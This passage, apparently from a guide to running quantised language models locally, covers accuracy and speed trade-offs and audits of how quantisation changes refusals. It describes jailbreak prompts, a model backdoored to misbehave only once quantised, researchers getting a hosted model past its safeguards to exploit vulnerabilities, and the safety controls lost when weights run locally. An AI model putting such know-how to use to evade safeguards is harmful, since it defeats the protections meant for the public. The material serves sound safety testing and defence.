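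In many failures, the quantised model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The three-bit AWQ version of the 1.5B model did this in 139 of its 265 errors, compared with 19 of the original model's 72. GPT-5 classified the errors, and its classifications had matched human judgements in over 95 percent of cases. When asked for the largest eight-digit binary number in base 10, the three-bit version correctly worked out 255. Its reasoning then turned to whether "eight-digit" might mean something else, and it never finished.

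To find the cause, Lotfi and colleagues gave the original and quantised models the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. Quantisation hardly changed the probabilities of digits and mathematical symbols. The models differed most where the original spread its probability across several tokens. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" are likely at those points, so a small change in the probabilities can make the model start another round of checking.

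Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores of 50 such tokens raised the three-bit AWQ version from 47.0 to 61.2 percent and cut its reasoning to 12,900 tokens. These figures are for the best of eight settings, chosen by results on the same benchmarks, so the gain is somewhat inflated. The method also shortened the original model's reasoning. llama.cpp has a setting for adjusting individual tokens' scores, so a local user can try the method without changing the model file.

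Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in newer models. The table shows changes from BF16, averaged over six reasoning benchmarks:

| Model and method | Accuracy, 4 bits | Tokens, 4 bits | Accuracy, 3 bits | Tokens, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, GPTQ | −0.9 points | +12% | −5.4 points | +49% |
| Qwen3 4B, AWQ | +0.7 points | +8% | −26.8 points | +276% |
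| Qwen3 30B A3B, GPTQ | −0.2 points | +4% | −0.1 points | +19% |
| Qwen3 30B A3B, AWQ | −0.7 points | +14% | −6.4 points | +33% |

Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so accuracy differences of a point or two mean little. Plain rounding to four bits, with no calibration, was much worse. It lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 11.3 points and made its reasoning 43 percent longer.

The calibration text also matters. When Lian and colleagues calibrated a three-bit GPTQ version of the 4B model on Wikipedia text, it averaged 28 percent accuracy and about 30,000 tokens. When they used the original model's own maths reasoning instead, it averaged 65 percent and 12,000 tokens. This may explain part of the gap between AWQ and GPTQ in the tests by Lotfi and colleagues, who calibrated GPTQ on reasoning and AWQ on general text. But it cannot explain all of it, because AWQ still did worse at three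 bits when Lian and colleagues calibrated both on maths reasoning.

None of these experiments used GGUF files. The GPTQ and AWQ versions use one scale for every 128 weights, while llama.cpp's four-bit formats use blocks of 32, and Q4_K_M stores some matrices in six bits. A Q4_K_M file may therefore do better than the four-bit models tested here, but checking this would require measuring its reasoning length.

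### When faster tokens make slower answers

The time for a long answer depends on its length as well as on decode speed:

time compared with the original = (tokens ÷ original tokens) ÷ (speed ÷ original speed)

Suppose the 1.5B model decodes 10 tokens per second in BF16 and 20 when quantised. At the output lengths measured on MATH-500, the original would take 8.6 minutes per problem. The four-bit GPTQ version would take 5.2 minutes, keeping most of its speed advantage. The three-bit AWQ version would take 19.5 minutes, more than twice as long as the original, despite decoding twice as fast. The gap is wider per correct answer, with the original needing 10 minutes of computing and the three-bit version 42.

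The effect can cancel out the speed gain even at four bits. Lian and colleagues ran a set of mixed reasoning tasks with Qwen3 4B on a GPU. The four-bit version generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in a separate speed test, but it took 292 seconds to complete the tasks, compared with 285 in BF16.

Agents have the same problem at every step. In a test of tool use over several turns, four-bit GPTQ lengthened the 4B model's reasoning by 13 percent and lowered its success rate from 52.1 to 50.9 percent. At three bits, the success rate fell to 31.4 percent. The number of tool calls hardly changed.

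### A larger model at four bits or a smaller one at eight

A 14B model at four bits and a 7B model at eight bits both take up about 7 GB. The results of Lotfi and colleagues allow several such comparisons. The scores below are averages over five maths, science and programming benchmarks, and the sizes are nominal, excluding the quantisation scales. Where there are two scores, they come from GPTQ and AWQ.

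| Smaller model, more bits | Score | Larger model, fewer bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B in BF16 (3 GB) | 48.5 | 7B at 3 bits (2.6 GB) | 56.0–57.3 |
| 7B at 8 bits (7 GB) | 61.7 | 14B at 4 bits (7 GB) | 70.4–72.8 |
| 14B at 8 bits (14 GB) | 71.9 | 32B at 3 bits (12 GB) | 72.6–72.9 |
| 14B at 8 bits (14 GB) | 71.9 | 32B at 4 bits (16 GB) | 78.0–78.1 |

The larger model at four bits is the better choice. The 14B model leads the 7B model by about ten points, far more than the 7B model could gain from higher precision, since it scores only 63.5 even in BF16. At three bits, the advantage of a larger model shrinks, and between 14B and 32B it nearly disappears.

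The models in this comparison date from early 2025, and the 32B model was trained differently from the others. The eight-bit versions also quantise the activations and the KV cache, but this matters little because they score close to BF16.

The larger model takes about twice as long at prefill, because a 14B model needs twice as much arithmetic as a 7B model. Decode takes about the same time per token for both, because their files are the same size. For short questions about long documents on a plain CPU, the smaller model may be more practical.

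### Two-bit builds

The advice reverses at two bits. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) quantised two Qwen3 models with GPTQ. The 32B model at two bits takes up about 8 GB, as much as the 8B model at eight bits, but it scored 65.0 percent on MATH-500. The 8B model scored 92.4 percent in FP16, and quantising it to eight bits would be unlikely to lower that score much. At two bits, the 8B model scored 17.2 percent.

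Testing only on easy tasks can miss the damage done by two-bit quantisation. The two-bit 32B model scored 93.3 percent on GSM8K, compared with 95.8 percent in FP16, and finished this and other easy tasks about 2.6 times as fast. On harder tasks, and on most tasks with the 8B model, the two-bit versions often repeated themselves until they reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. They generated each token 1.6 to 3 times as fast as FP16, but their overall speed on one large group of these tasks was only 0.23 times that of FP16. A limit of 4,000 tokens would have cut off the repetition and made the two-bit versions look much faster.

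Alimaskina and colleagues propose a program that interrupts the model when the same sequence of 20 tokens has occurred four times within the last 1,024. If the model has already given an answer, the program returns it. Otherwise, it starts again with the FP16 model. This raised the 8B model's score from 17.2 to 74.2 percent. But the device must then have room for the FP16 model, so anyone who chose two bits to save memory loses that benefit.

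Better ways of storing two-bit weights help less than simple benchmarks suggest. Sukthanker and colleagues used codebooks to quantise Llama 3.1 8B to two bits. The model scored 65.1 on question answering, compared with 73.1 in BF16, but its score on writing out maths solutions or program code fell from 42.9 to 9.6. Calibrating on reasoning text raised the writing score to 26.6. Qwen3 30B A3B lost much less on the same writing tasks, falling from 61.8 to 54.0.

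Their results also allow a comparison at about 2 GB of memory, between Llama 3.1 8B at two bits and Phi-4-mini, a 3.8B model, at four bits. Phi-4-mini scored 69.3 on question answering and 65.8 on the writing tasks. Its question-answering score was four points higher than the two-bit Llama's, even though Llama is the stronger model in BF16.

These figures do not apply directly to Q2_K files, which Kurt did not test and which average more than three bits per weight. Nor do they apply directly to models trained to use very few bits per weight, such as PrismML's.

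### Long texts

Quantising the weights gains less speed as the KV cache grows. In theory, Llama 3.1 8B decodes 3.6 times as fast with 4.5-bit weights as with BF16 weights when the context is short, but only 2.3 times as fast after 32,000 tokens.

Software can add a further slowdown. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Mistral 7B in BF16 took about 67 ms per token on the L4 after 2,048 tokens of text and 157 ms after 16,384. Data per token grew by only 13 percent, so smaller weights would not have removed most of the delay.

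The cache can be quantised too, and eight bits seem to preserve quality. Lotfi and colleagues tested a method that stores weights, activations and cache in eight bits, and average scores for four models changed by between −1.9 and +1.2 points. When all three were stored in four bits, the 14B model lost nothing, but the others lost 7 to 12 points. Part of that loss may come from quantising the activations.

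These models had to keep track of thousands of tokens that they had written themselves. None of these benchmarks covers the different task of finding a clause in a 30,000-token contract. Anyone who needs a model for long documents should compare a four-bit and an eight-bit file on their own documents.

### Languages other than English

Quantisation could harm a model's performance more in languages that were rare in its training data. Afariogun and colleagues tested this with news articles in English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. For Gemma 2 2B, going from 16 bits to Q4_K_M raised perplexity by 3.3 percent in English but 8.3 percent in both Hausa and Igbo. The newer Gemma 4 E2B showed no such pattern, with perplexity changes between −4.3 and +6.0 percent.

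The models also had to sort 400 articles into four topics. Only one of the nine quantised versions differed significantly from its original. Gemma 2 2B in Q4_K_M format improved from 81.8 to 86.0 percent, even though its perplexity had risen more than that of any other version.

Classifying articles is an easy task, and there were only 80 articles per language, so a loss of a few points in one language could go unnoticed. The result supports using Q4_K_M to classify texts in these languages. It is weak evidence that Q4_K_M is good enough for writing in them, where a wrong word or tone mark counts as an error.

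### When 16 or 32 bits are still worth it

FP32 weights bring almost no benefit when running a finished model. Converting BF16 weights to FP32 only adds zeros, so the file doubles in size without making the model more accurate.

FP32 is useful in training, where the program adds up many tiny changes. According to Sukthanker and colleagues, a common training method keeps two running averages per weight in FP32. For an 8B model, these take 64 GB.

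The 16-bit version of a model (BF16 or FP16) is the best starting point for further training or for making quantised files, and it is the reference for checking a compressed copy. It is also worth using for small reasoning models. In BF16, the 1.5B model solved 24.4 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 17.8 percent at four bits, and its file is only about 3 GB. However, an eight-bit version averaged as well as BF16 across the five benchmarks, so Q8_0 is sensible to try first.

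A 16-bit file can also be faster than a quantised one if the prompt is long and the answer very short. On Kurt's server, F16 processed prompts faster than 10 of the 13 quantised formats. At the measured speeds, a 4,000-token document would take 50 seconds in F16, 67 in Q6_K and 41 in Q4_0. When a model sorts documents by giving one-word answers, the choice of format should therefore depend on measured prefill speed, not file size.

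## Does a quantised model still refuse what the original refused?

It usually does, at about the same rate, but some four-bit copies refuse far less often than the original and others refuse more often. Neither the number of bits nor a quality score reliably predicts which copies will change.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and normally test this on the full-precision model. Many local users run a four-bit copy made by someone else, often after checking only that it still answers well. Quantisation may damage refusal more easily than general ability. The first few tokens of a reply tend to determine whether the model refuses, so a small change in the scores for those tokens can change the whole answer.

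### Three models and their four-bit copies

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with quantised copies. The main copy of each model used four bits per weight, in blocks of 64 weights, which is the default in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Kaya chose the main tests before collecting their data, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

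The original and the copy received the same prompts. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, phrased to get around a model's refusals. The other was a stress test of 562 harmful requests under conditions that make refusing harder than in ordinary use. A larger model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of stress-test replies by hand, without seeing which model wrote each reply.

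An eight-bit copy served as the baseline for changes that occur by chance. It predicts text almost exactly as well as the original, but only 7 to 35 percent of its stress-test replies matched the original's token for token, depending on the model. The judge's label changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points. A single reply that changes from refusal to compliance is therefore not evidence of damage.

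At four bits, the share of prompts with which each model complied changed as follows:

| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 points | +6.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 points | −1.6 points |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of the jailbreak prompts in BF16 and 34.8 percent at four bits. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate in the stress test rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent.

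The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2 percent compared with 9.5, so it did not get better at recognising harm. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. Kaya had not planned the comparison of jailbreak-style requests in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

### What the shuffled errors show

Four-bit rounding might disturb refusal simply because of the size of its errors, or the particular errors might matter. To test this, Kaya built copies of the model with artificial errors of the same overall size. If a weight of 0.12 rounds to 0.10, its error is −0.02. A shuffled copy gives that error to another weight in the same block, and a random copy replaces the errors with random numbers. A mirrored copy reverses the sign of each error, so this weight becomes 0.14.

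Compliance changed by an average of only −1.1 points across the six shuffled and random copies of Llama-3.2-3B, and by +0.4 points across those of Qwen2.5-3B. In the mirrored copies it changed by +3.7 and −3.0 points, the opposite direction to the copies with the real errors, although neither change was significant alone. The effect grew with the size of the real errors. Llama-3.2-3B complied 5.8 points less often with half the error and 17.8 points less often with twice the error.

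The direction of the change therefore depends mainly on which weights get which errors. The evidence for this is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled copies alone averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real effect, and six artificial copies are too few to show how much of that effect any similar disturbance would cause. The half-error copy of Llama also predicted text almost as well as the original, so a perplexity check would probably not have revealed the change in refusals.

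If the pattern of errors matters, different four-bit formats should have different effects. Kaya tested several on the two combinations of model and test that had shown a change:

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm, 8 bits | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| mlx-lm, 4 bits | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
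| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's compliance rate. For Qwen2.5-3B, its extra half bit per weight does not explain this, because an mlx-lm build with smaller blocks also used 5.00 bits per weight and still raised compliance by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M chooses its scales differently and so makes different errors, which had no clear net effect on compliance in these two models. It still changed the judge's label on 15.8 percent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Nothing Kaya measured predicts which builds will change compliance, so Q4_K_M may change it in other models.

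The study has clear limits, most of which Kaya states:

- It covers three small models from two developers, and the models always chose the most likely token, whereas chat programs usually sample.
- Replies stopped after 128 tokens, which cut many of them off.
- The two tests used different prompts, and Kaya chose the confirmatory jailbreak test after seeing the effect in 200 earlier prompts.
- The GGUF files had no importance matrix, unlike many third-party files.
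- Only the stress test has human labels, all by Kaya. They put the shift in Qwen2.5-3B at 19.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.0 to 33.4, because the judge missed many replies that had begun to comply.

### Why the audits disagree

Other audits of quantised models disagree. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format. In nine, quality scores improved or fell by no more than two points, while refusals fell by more than ten points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ or GPTQ builds tested, and refusals in those seven fell by 12 to 68 points.

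*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found a much milder effect in about 322,000 replies from nine models. With four-bit AWQ, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, stayed the same or fell in seven models. It clearly rose in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, from 18.5 to 36.0 percent.

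The quantisation format explains part of the conflict. In Kadadekar's data, no Q4_K_M file changed refusals by more than 2.7 points according to the judge model, while the largest change was 16.4 points for Q2_K and 56.8 for AWQ. A claim about "four-bit models" can therefore hold for AWQ but not for Q4_K_M. But Prasad and Pal also used AWQ, so the choice of models must matter too. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 quantised variants of four models and found that no method was consistently the safest across models, precisions and benchmarks.

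Some of Kadadekar's worst builds seem to have been damaged overall. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the same data, attributes the smallest Llama model's higher quality scores to degenerate, repetitive output. A better quality test might have caught those builds. The losses of 12 to 23 points in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B are harder to attribute to overall damage, because those models' quality scores stayed close to the originals'.

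How researchers count refusals can change the result more than the quantisation format does. For Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, the refusal rates from a keyword search and a judge model differed by 65 points. A keyword search looks for phrases such as "I cannot", so it misses refusals worded differently and can count an answer as a refusal when it apologises and then complies. Kadadekar's 68-point loss for one GPTQ build is also larger than the biggest change the judge measured with GPTQ, 51 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9 percent of 11,470 answers, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the large losses.

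An automatic classifier can also mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that Gemma 7B produced only invalid or irrelevant text when quantised with SmoothQuant, yet on two benchmarks the classifiers gave it an attack success rate of 100 percent. The paper left it out of the later analysis.

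Random sampling can also mislead an audit that counts individual changes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen ran four models under 20 sampling settings without changing their weights. On 18 to 28 percent of harmful prompts, the model refused under some settings and complied under others. Prasad and Pal found that raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, did more to make decisions unstable than to raise the average attack success rate. An audit that runs each prompt only once will therefore count an alarming number of lost refusals for any build.

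A mismatched baseline can also make quantisation look more harmful than it is. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists an attack success rate of 0.3 percent for Llama 2 7B and 42.4 percent after four-bit AWQ. The second figure comes from a test with changed sampling settings, under which the unquantised model already reached 29.8 percent, so AWQ added 12.6 points.

Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that train the model further while quantising it. With harmless training text, one of them, QLoRA, raised the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B to 42.3 percent at four bits and 41.7 percent at eight. Rounding to eight bits causes only tiny errors, so the extra training is the likelier cause. Ten harmful examples in the training text pushed the rate at four bits to between 71 and 85 percent. Kharinaev and colleagues also found QLoRA less safe than methods that only round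 the weights. A buyer of a "quantised" model therefore has reason to ask whether its maker also retrained it.

Compressing the KV cache can affect refusals too, even if the weights stay the same. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that Mistral 7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. They tested eleven models and found no bit width that was safe for all of them.

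### Other languages and bias

Most of these audits used English prompts. Al Hakim and colleagues also tested Korean and Arabic. The table shows the share of safe answers to harmful requests before and after four-bit GPTQ:

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |
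| Gemma 7B | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |

The quantised Qwen model lost 7 points on safety in Korean and 9 in Arabic, which an English test would not have shown. Nonsensical or irrelevant answers do not count as safe, so part of the loss may reflect poorer command of the language. For Llama, the original model's gap between languages is far larger than anything quantisation added. Models quantised with the eight-bit methods FP8 and LLM.int8() generally stayed closer to the originals.

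The effects on social bias were smaller and went in both directions. On StereoSet, a model without bias prefers the stereotypical sentence in 50 percent of cases. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.8 percent originally and 50.4 percent with AWQ. On a similar English test, most quantised versions of Llama and Qwen were slightly less biased than the originals. Gemma got worse at recognising toxic comments about social groups with AWQ, but the original was no better than chance.

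Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, criticise earlier studies for relying on aggregate scores, which can hide opposite changes for different groups. They also criticise them for comparing the original model with only one quantised version. A single comparison cannot show whether bias grows gradually or appears suddenly below a certain precision.

### Repairing refusals

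One repair leaves the weights most important to safety unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight as

safety score = I_safe − β × I_general

where I_safe is the weight's influence on the model's error on a set of harmful requests, I_general its influence on the error in ordinary tasks, and β a factor that balances the two. Influence is the average squared gradient, which measures how strongly the error responds to a small change in the weight. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60 percent of weights in FP16 and quantise the rest with AWQ. Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

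| Measure | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, HEx-PHI benchmark | 9.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Safe answers, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Safe answers, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Safe answers, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

The protected version gave many more safe answers in Korean and Arabic than the original did. Keeping some weights at their original precision cannot explain that increase, so the remaining rounding errors may have made the model more likely to refuse, as in Kaya's Llama copy. The study's safety benchmarks do not measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the protected version may also refuse more of those requests without the benchmarks showing it.

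The repair also loses most of the memory saving. With 60 percent of the weights in 16 bits and 40 percent in four, the average is 11.2 bits per weight before scales, or 11.2 GB for an 8B model, which is more than a Q8_0 file. Keeping only 20 percent in 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. The attack success rate stayed low at that setting, but accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell by 2.7 points.

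Chen and colleagues developed Q-resafe to repair a model's safety after quantisation. It uses the original model to build a set of preferred and rejected answers, then trains the quantised model to favour the preferred ones, changing only the weights it identifies as critical to safety. They report that this restores safety to the original model's level with little loss of usefulness.

Al Hakim and colleagues compared their method of choosing which weights to protect with Q-resafe's, leaving out the retraining step. With 60 percent of weights protected, neither method was clearly safer. Q-resafe's had a lower attack success rate on one benchmark (3.8 percent compared with 4.3) and a higher rate on another (8.3 compared with 7.3). For someone running a model at home, using an eight-bit file is a simpler remedy if it fits into memory.

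### Trusting a file that someone else made

An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once quantised. Safety tests of the original therefore cannot show that a quantised file is safe, even if the person who converted it was honest.

Users often cannot verify the conversion either. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that following the published steps reproduced 16-bit files exactly but not the quantised weights, partly because the importance matrix could not be recomputed. It recommends that GGUF files record the version and build settings of the program that made them. An exact match would prove only that the conversion was done as claimed, since a bad original would pass the same check.

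A quantised file from the model's developer is the safest download. Converting the developer's 16-bit weights oneself is the next best option, and is quick for a small model. Either way, the file to test is the one that will run.

### How to compare a build with its original

Inspecting the model's internals is no substitute for reading its answers. Kadadekar tried four internal measures, and none reliably separated the dangerous builds from the others. Kaya found that four-bit rounding shifted activations associated with refusal, but similar shifts also occurred in builds whose behaviour had not changed. A useful test compares replies:

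1. Choose about 400 harmful requests from public test sets and about 200 harmless ones that resemble them, in the languages the model will have to handle. Decide beforehand how large a change is acceptable, for example five points.
2. Run the original, an eight-bit copy and the four-bit file with the same prompts, chat template, system prompt and length limit. Set the temperature to zero for the main comparison. If the original does not fit into memory, use the eight-bit copy as the reference.
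3. Have a judge model label whether each reply does what the request asked, and hide which build wrote it. Read the pairs with different labels yourself, along with a sample of the others.
4. Count the prompts on which only the original complied (b) and those on which only the four-bit file complied (c). With n prompts, the shift is (c − b) ÷ n. Do the same for the eight-bit copy.
5. Repeat the test several times at the temperature and with the cache format that the model will use in practice.

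For Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya found b = 54 and c = 13 with n = 400, so the shift was −41 ÷ 400, or −10.3 percentage points. If quantisation had no overall effect, the 67 prompts on which the two versions differed should split about evenly. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million trials.

The margin of error is roughly 2 × √(b + c) ÷ n, which is 4 points in this example. With 100 prompts and the same share of differing replies, it would be 8 points, too wide to detect most of the changes that Kaya found. Running 600 prompts through three builds of a small model, with replies of up to 128 tokens, generates at most 230,400 tokens. At 20 tokens per second, that takes a little over three hours, plus time for prefill and judging.

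If the four-bit model complies with more harmful requests than the chosen limit allows, another format of the same size may do better, but it needs the same test. If the four-bit model refuses more harmful and harmless requests than the original did, it is less useful and no better at telling them apart.

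## Which safety controls are lost when a model runs locally?

A model downloaded and run at home keeps only the refusal behaviour it learned in training. A hosted model's other safeguards consist of software, accounts and staff on the provider's side, so they are missing on the user's machine unless someone adds a replacement. A model built into a phone or PC keeps more of these safeguards because the maker still controls the software around it.

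### One model under two names

In November 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released two products that share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so any customer can use it. Organisations that need the restricted abilities for security work or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

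Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so most of the difference between them must lie in the surrounding software and in the rules about who may use each one. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of either, but a copy of Fable's weights running on someone's own server would lack Fable's filters and access checks.

### Controls on a single request

Trained refusal is part of the weights, so every copy of the file includes it, though quantisation can alter it. On its own, it stops only some harmful requests. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a study of safeguards for small models, found that Qwen3-4B with no other protection blocked 69 percent of 200 harmful prompts. Anyone who has the weights can also remove trained refusal easily.

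The system prompt is text that the operator of a service puts before the user's first message, for example to give the assistant a role or list subjects to avoid. Users of a hosted chat service normally cannot edit it. Someone who runs llama.cpp writes their own system prompt or leaves it empty, while a hospital with its own server writes one for its staff. Because the system prompt is part of the model's input, it can steer answers but is a weak barrier against a determined user.

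Filters check the prompt, the answer or both. They are usually classifiers, small models trained to sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "possibly harmful". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that stop Fable 5 from responding when they detect a potentially harmful request or answer. The user gets a notice, and the older model Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

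A classifier will block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, so the provider has to choose which mistake to accept. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. As a result, many jailbreaks unlock only requests in the margin and not the dangerous ones. For Fable 5, the company made the margin wider than in any earlier release and expected the false alarms to frustrate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology. A provider can adjust a filter this way for all its users without retraining the model.

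None of this comes with a downloaded model file. Some developers publish guard models separately, but the user has to find one, install it and connect it to the chat program.

### Controls on the user

**Identity checks** help decide who can use a hosted model, but a model running from a file on a laptop needs no account. Security teams and life scientists apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Ordinary accounts face much weaker checks. In June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its customers' nationality in real time. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but people there have reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

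**Rate limits** cap the number of requests an account can send in a given period. Providers use them largely to share out computing capacity, but they also slow down anyone who tries thousands of wordings to get past a filter. On a local machine, only the hardware limits how fast someone can try, and no provider sees the failed attempts. A laptop that decodes 10 tokens per second can write 864,000 tokens a day, or 2,880 answers of 300 tokens if prefill takes no time.

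**Monitoring across conversations** looks for patterns that a single request does not reveal. Anthropic initially kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this rule carried "real costs" with customers. Three months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced steps to address complaints about data retention. Monitoring and privacy are hard to reconcile because a provider cannot search for patterns in conversations it doesn't keep. When a model runs locally, the provider has no conversations to monitor, and this privacy is one of the main reasons people run models that way.

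**Account bans** depend on that monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to write forged leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists, and OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write to editors and produce batches of social media comments.

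Most of these requests would look ordinary on their own, because plenty of people ask a chatbot to polish an article. But across each account, OpenAI could also see the language of the prompts and the use of VPNs. It could read reports that the operators had written for their superiors with ChatGPT's help, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The company then investigated whether the campaigns described in the reports had reached an audience. If the operators had edited their articles with a local model, OpenAI would have had no prompts to read or accounts to close.

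Bans have limits even on a hosted service. The earliest article in the Iranian campaign dates from July 2025, so the operation had been publishing for more than a year when OpenAI reported it. A ban also applies only to one company's models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators who used several companies' models, including a probably Russian group that had returned after earlier action against it.

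Some evidence of misuse also comes from outside the AI provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and other scams. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. If a local model had written the messages, a messaging service could still notice the scam and close the scammers' messaging accounts, but it could not pass the lead to anyone able to cut off the model.

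### Correction and withdrawal

A provider can switch off a model it hosts after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a vulnerability. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

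Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic disputed that the suspension was necessary and reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Withdrawing one model does little if others with the same ability remain available. Still, the episode shows that the company could remove a model from all its customers at once and later return it with a safeguard that customers did not have to install themselves.

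The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version, but the old file keeps working. A jailbreak that works on the old file will keep working for as long as people use that file, while the provider of a hosted model may block the same technique within weeks. An organisation that runs the model on its own server has to install the correction itself. One advantage of this permanence is that a clinic that depends on a local model cannot lose it overnight because of a government order to a company in another country.

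### What survives in each arrangement

The table compares the three arrangements that people call "local" with a hosted model, which can have all nine controls.

| Control | Where it sits on a hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's device | Model built in by the device maker | Open-weight model on an organisation's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | in the weights | survives, but the user can remove it | survives | survives, but the organisation can remove it |
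| System prompt | text added to each request | the user decides | the maker or app developer decides | the organisation decides |
| Filters on prompts and answers | separate software on the server | only if the user adds them | the maker can run them on the device | only if the organisation adds them |
| Identity checks | accounts | none | device and app-store accounts, with little vetting | staff accounts |
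| Rate limits | server | only the speed of the hardware | the operating system can limit apps | the organisation can set them |
| Monitoring across conversations | server logs | none | normally none by the maker | the organisation can keep logs |
| Account bans | accounts | none | the maker can remove an app from its store | the organisation can block an employee |
| Correction after release | server | the user must replace the file | system updates | the organisation must install it |
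| Withdrawal | server | not possible | possible through an update | only the organisation can do it |

An organisation can rebuild nearly every control for its own staff. These controls protect against a careless or malicious employee, but not if the organisation itself intends harm, because the people who would enforce them are the ones misusing the model.

None of this depends on the size of the computer, only on who holds the weights and controls the software around them.

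### Models built into phones and computers

Apple's Foundation Models framework is a programming interface that lets apps use the company's built-in language model. Apple's 2025 developer documentation describes two layers of protection. Apple trains the model to handle sensitive subjects with caution, and a filter checks both prompts and answers for content such as self-harm, violence and adult material. When the filter blocks something, the app receives an error instead of an answer.

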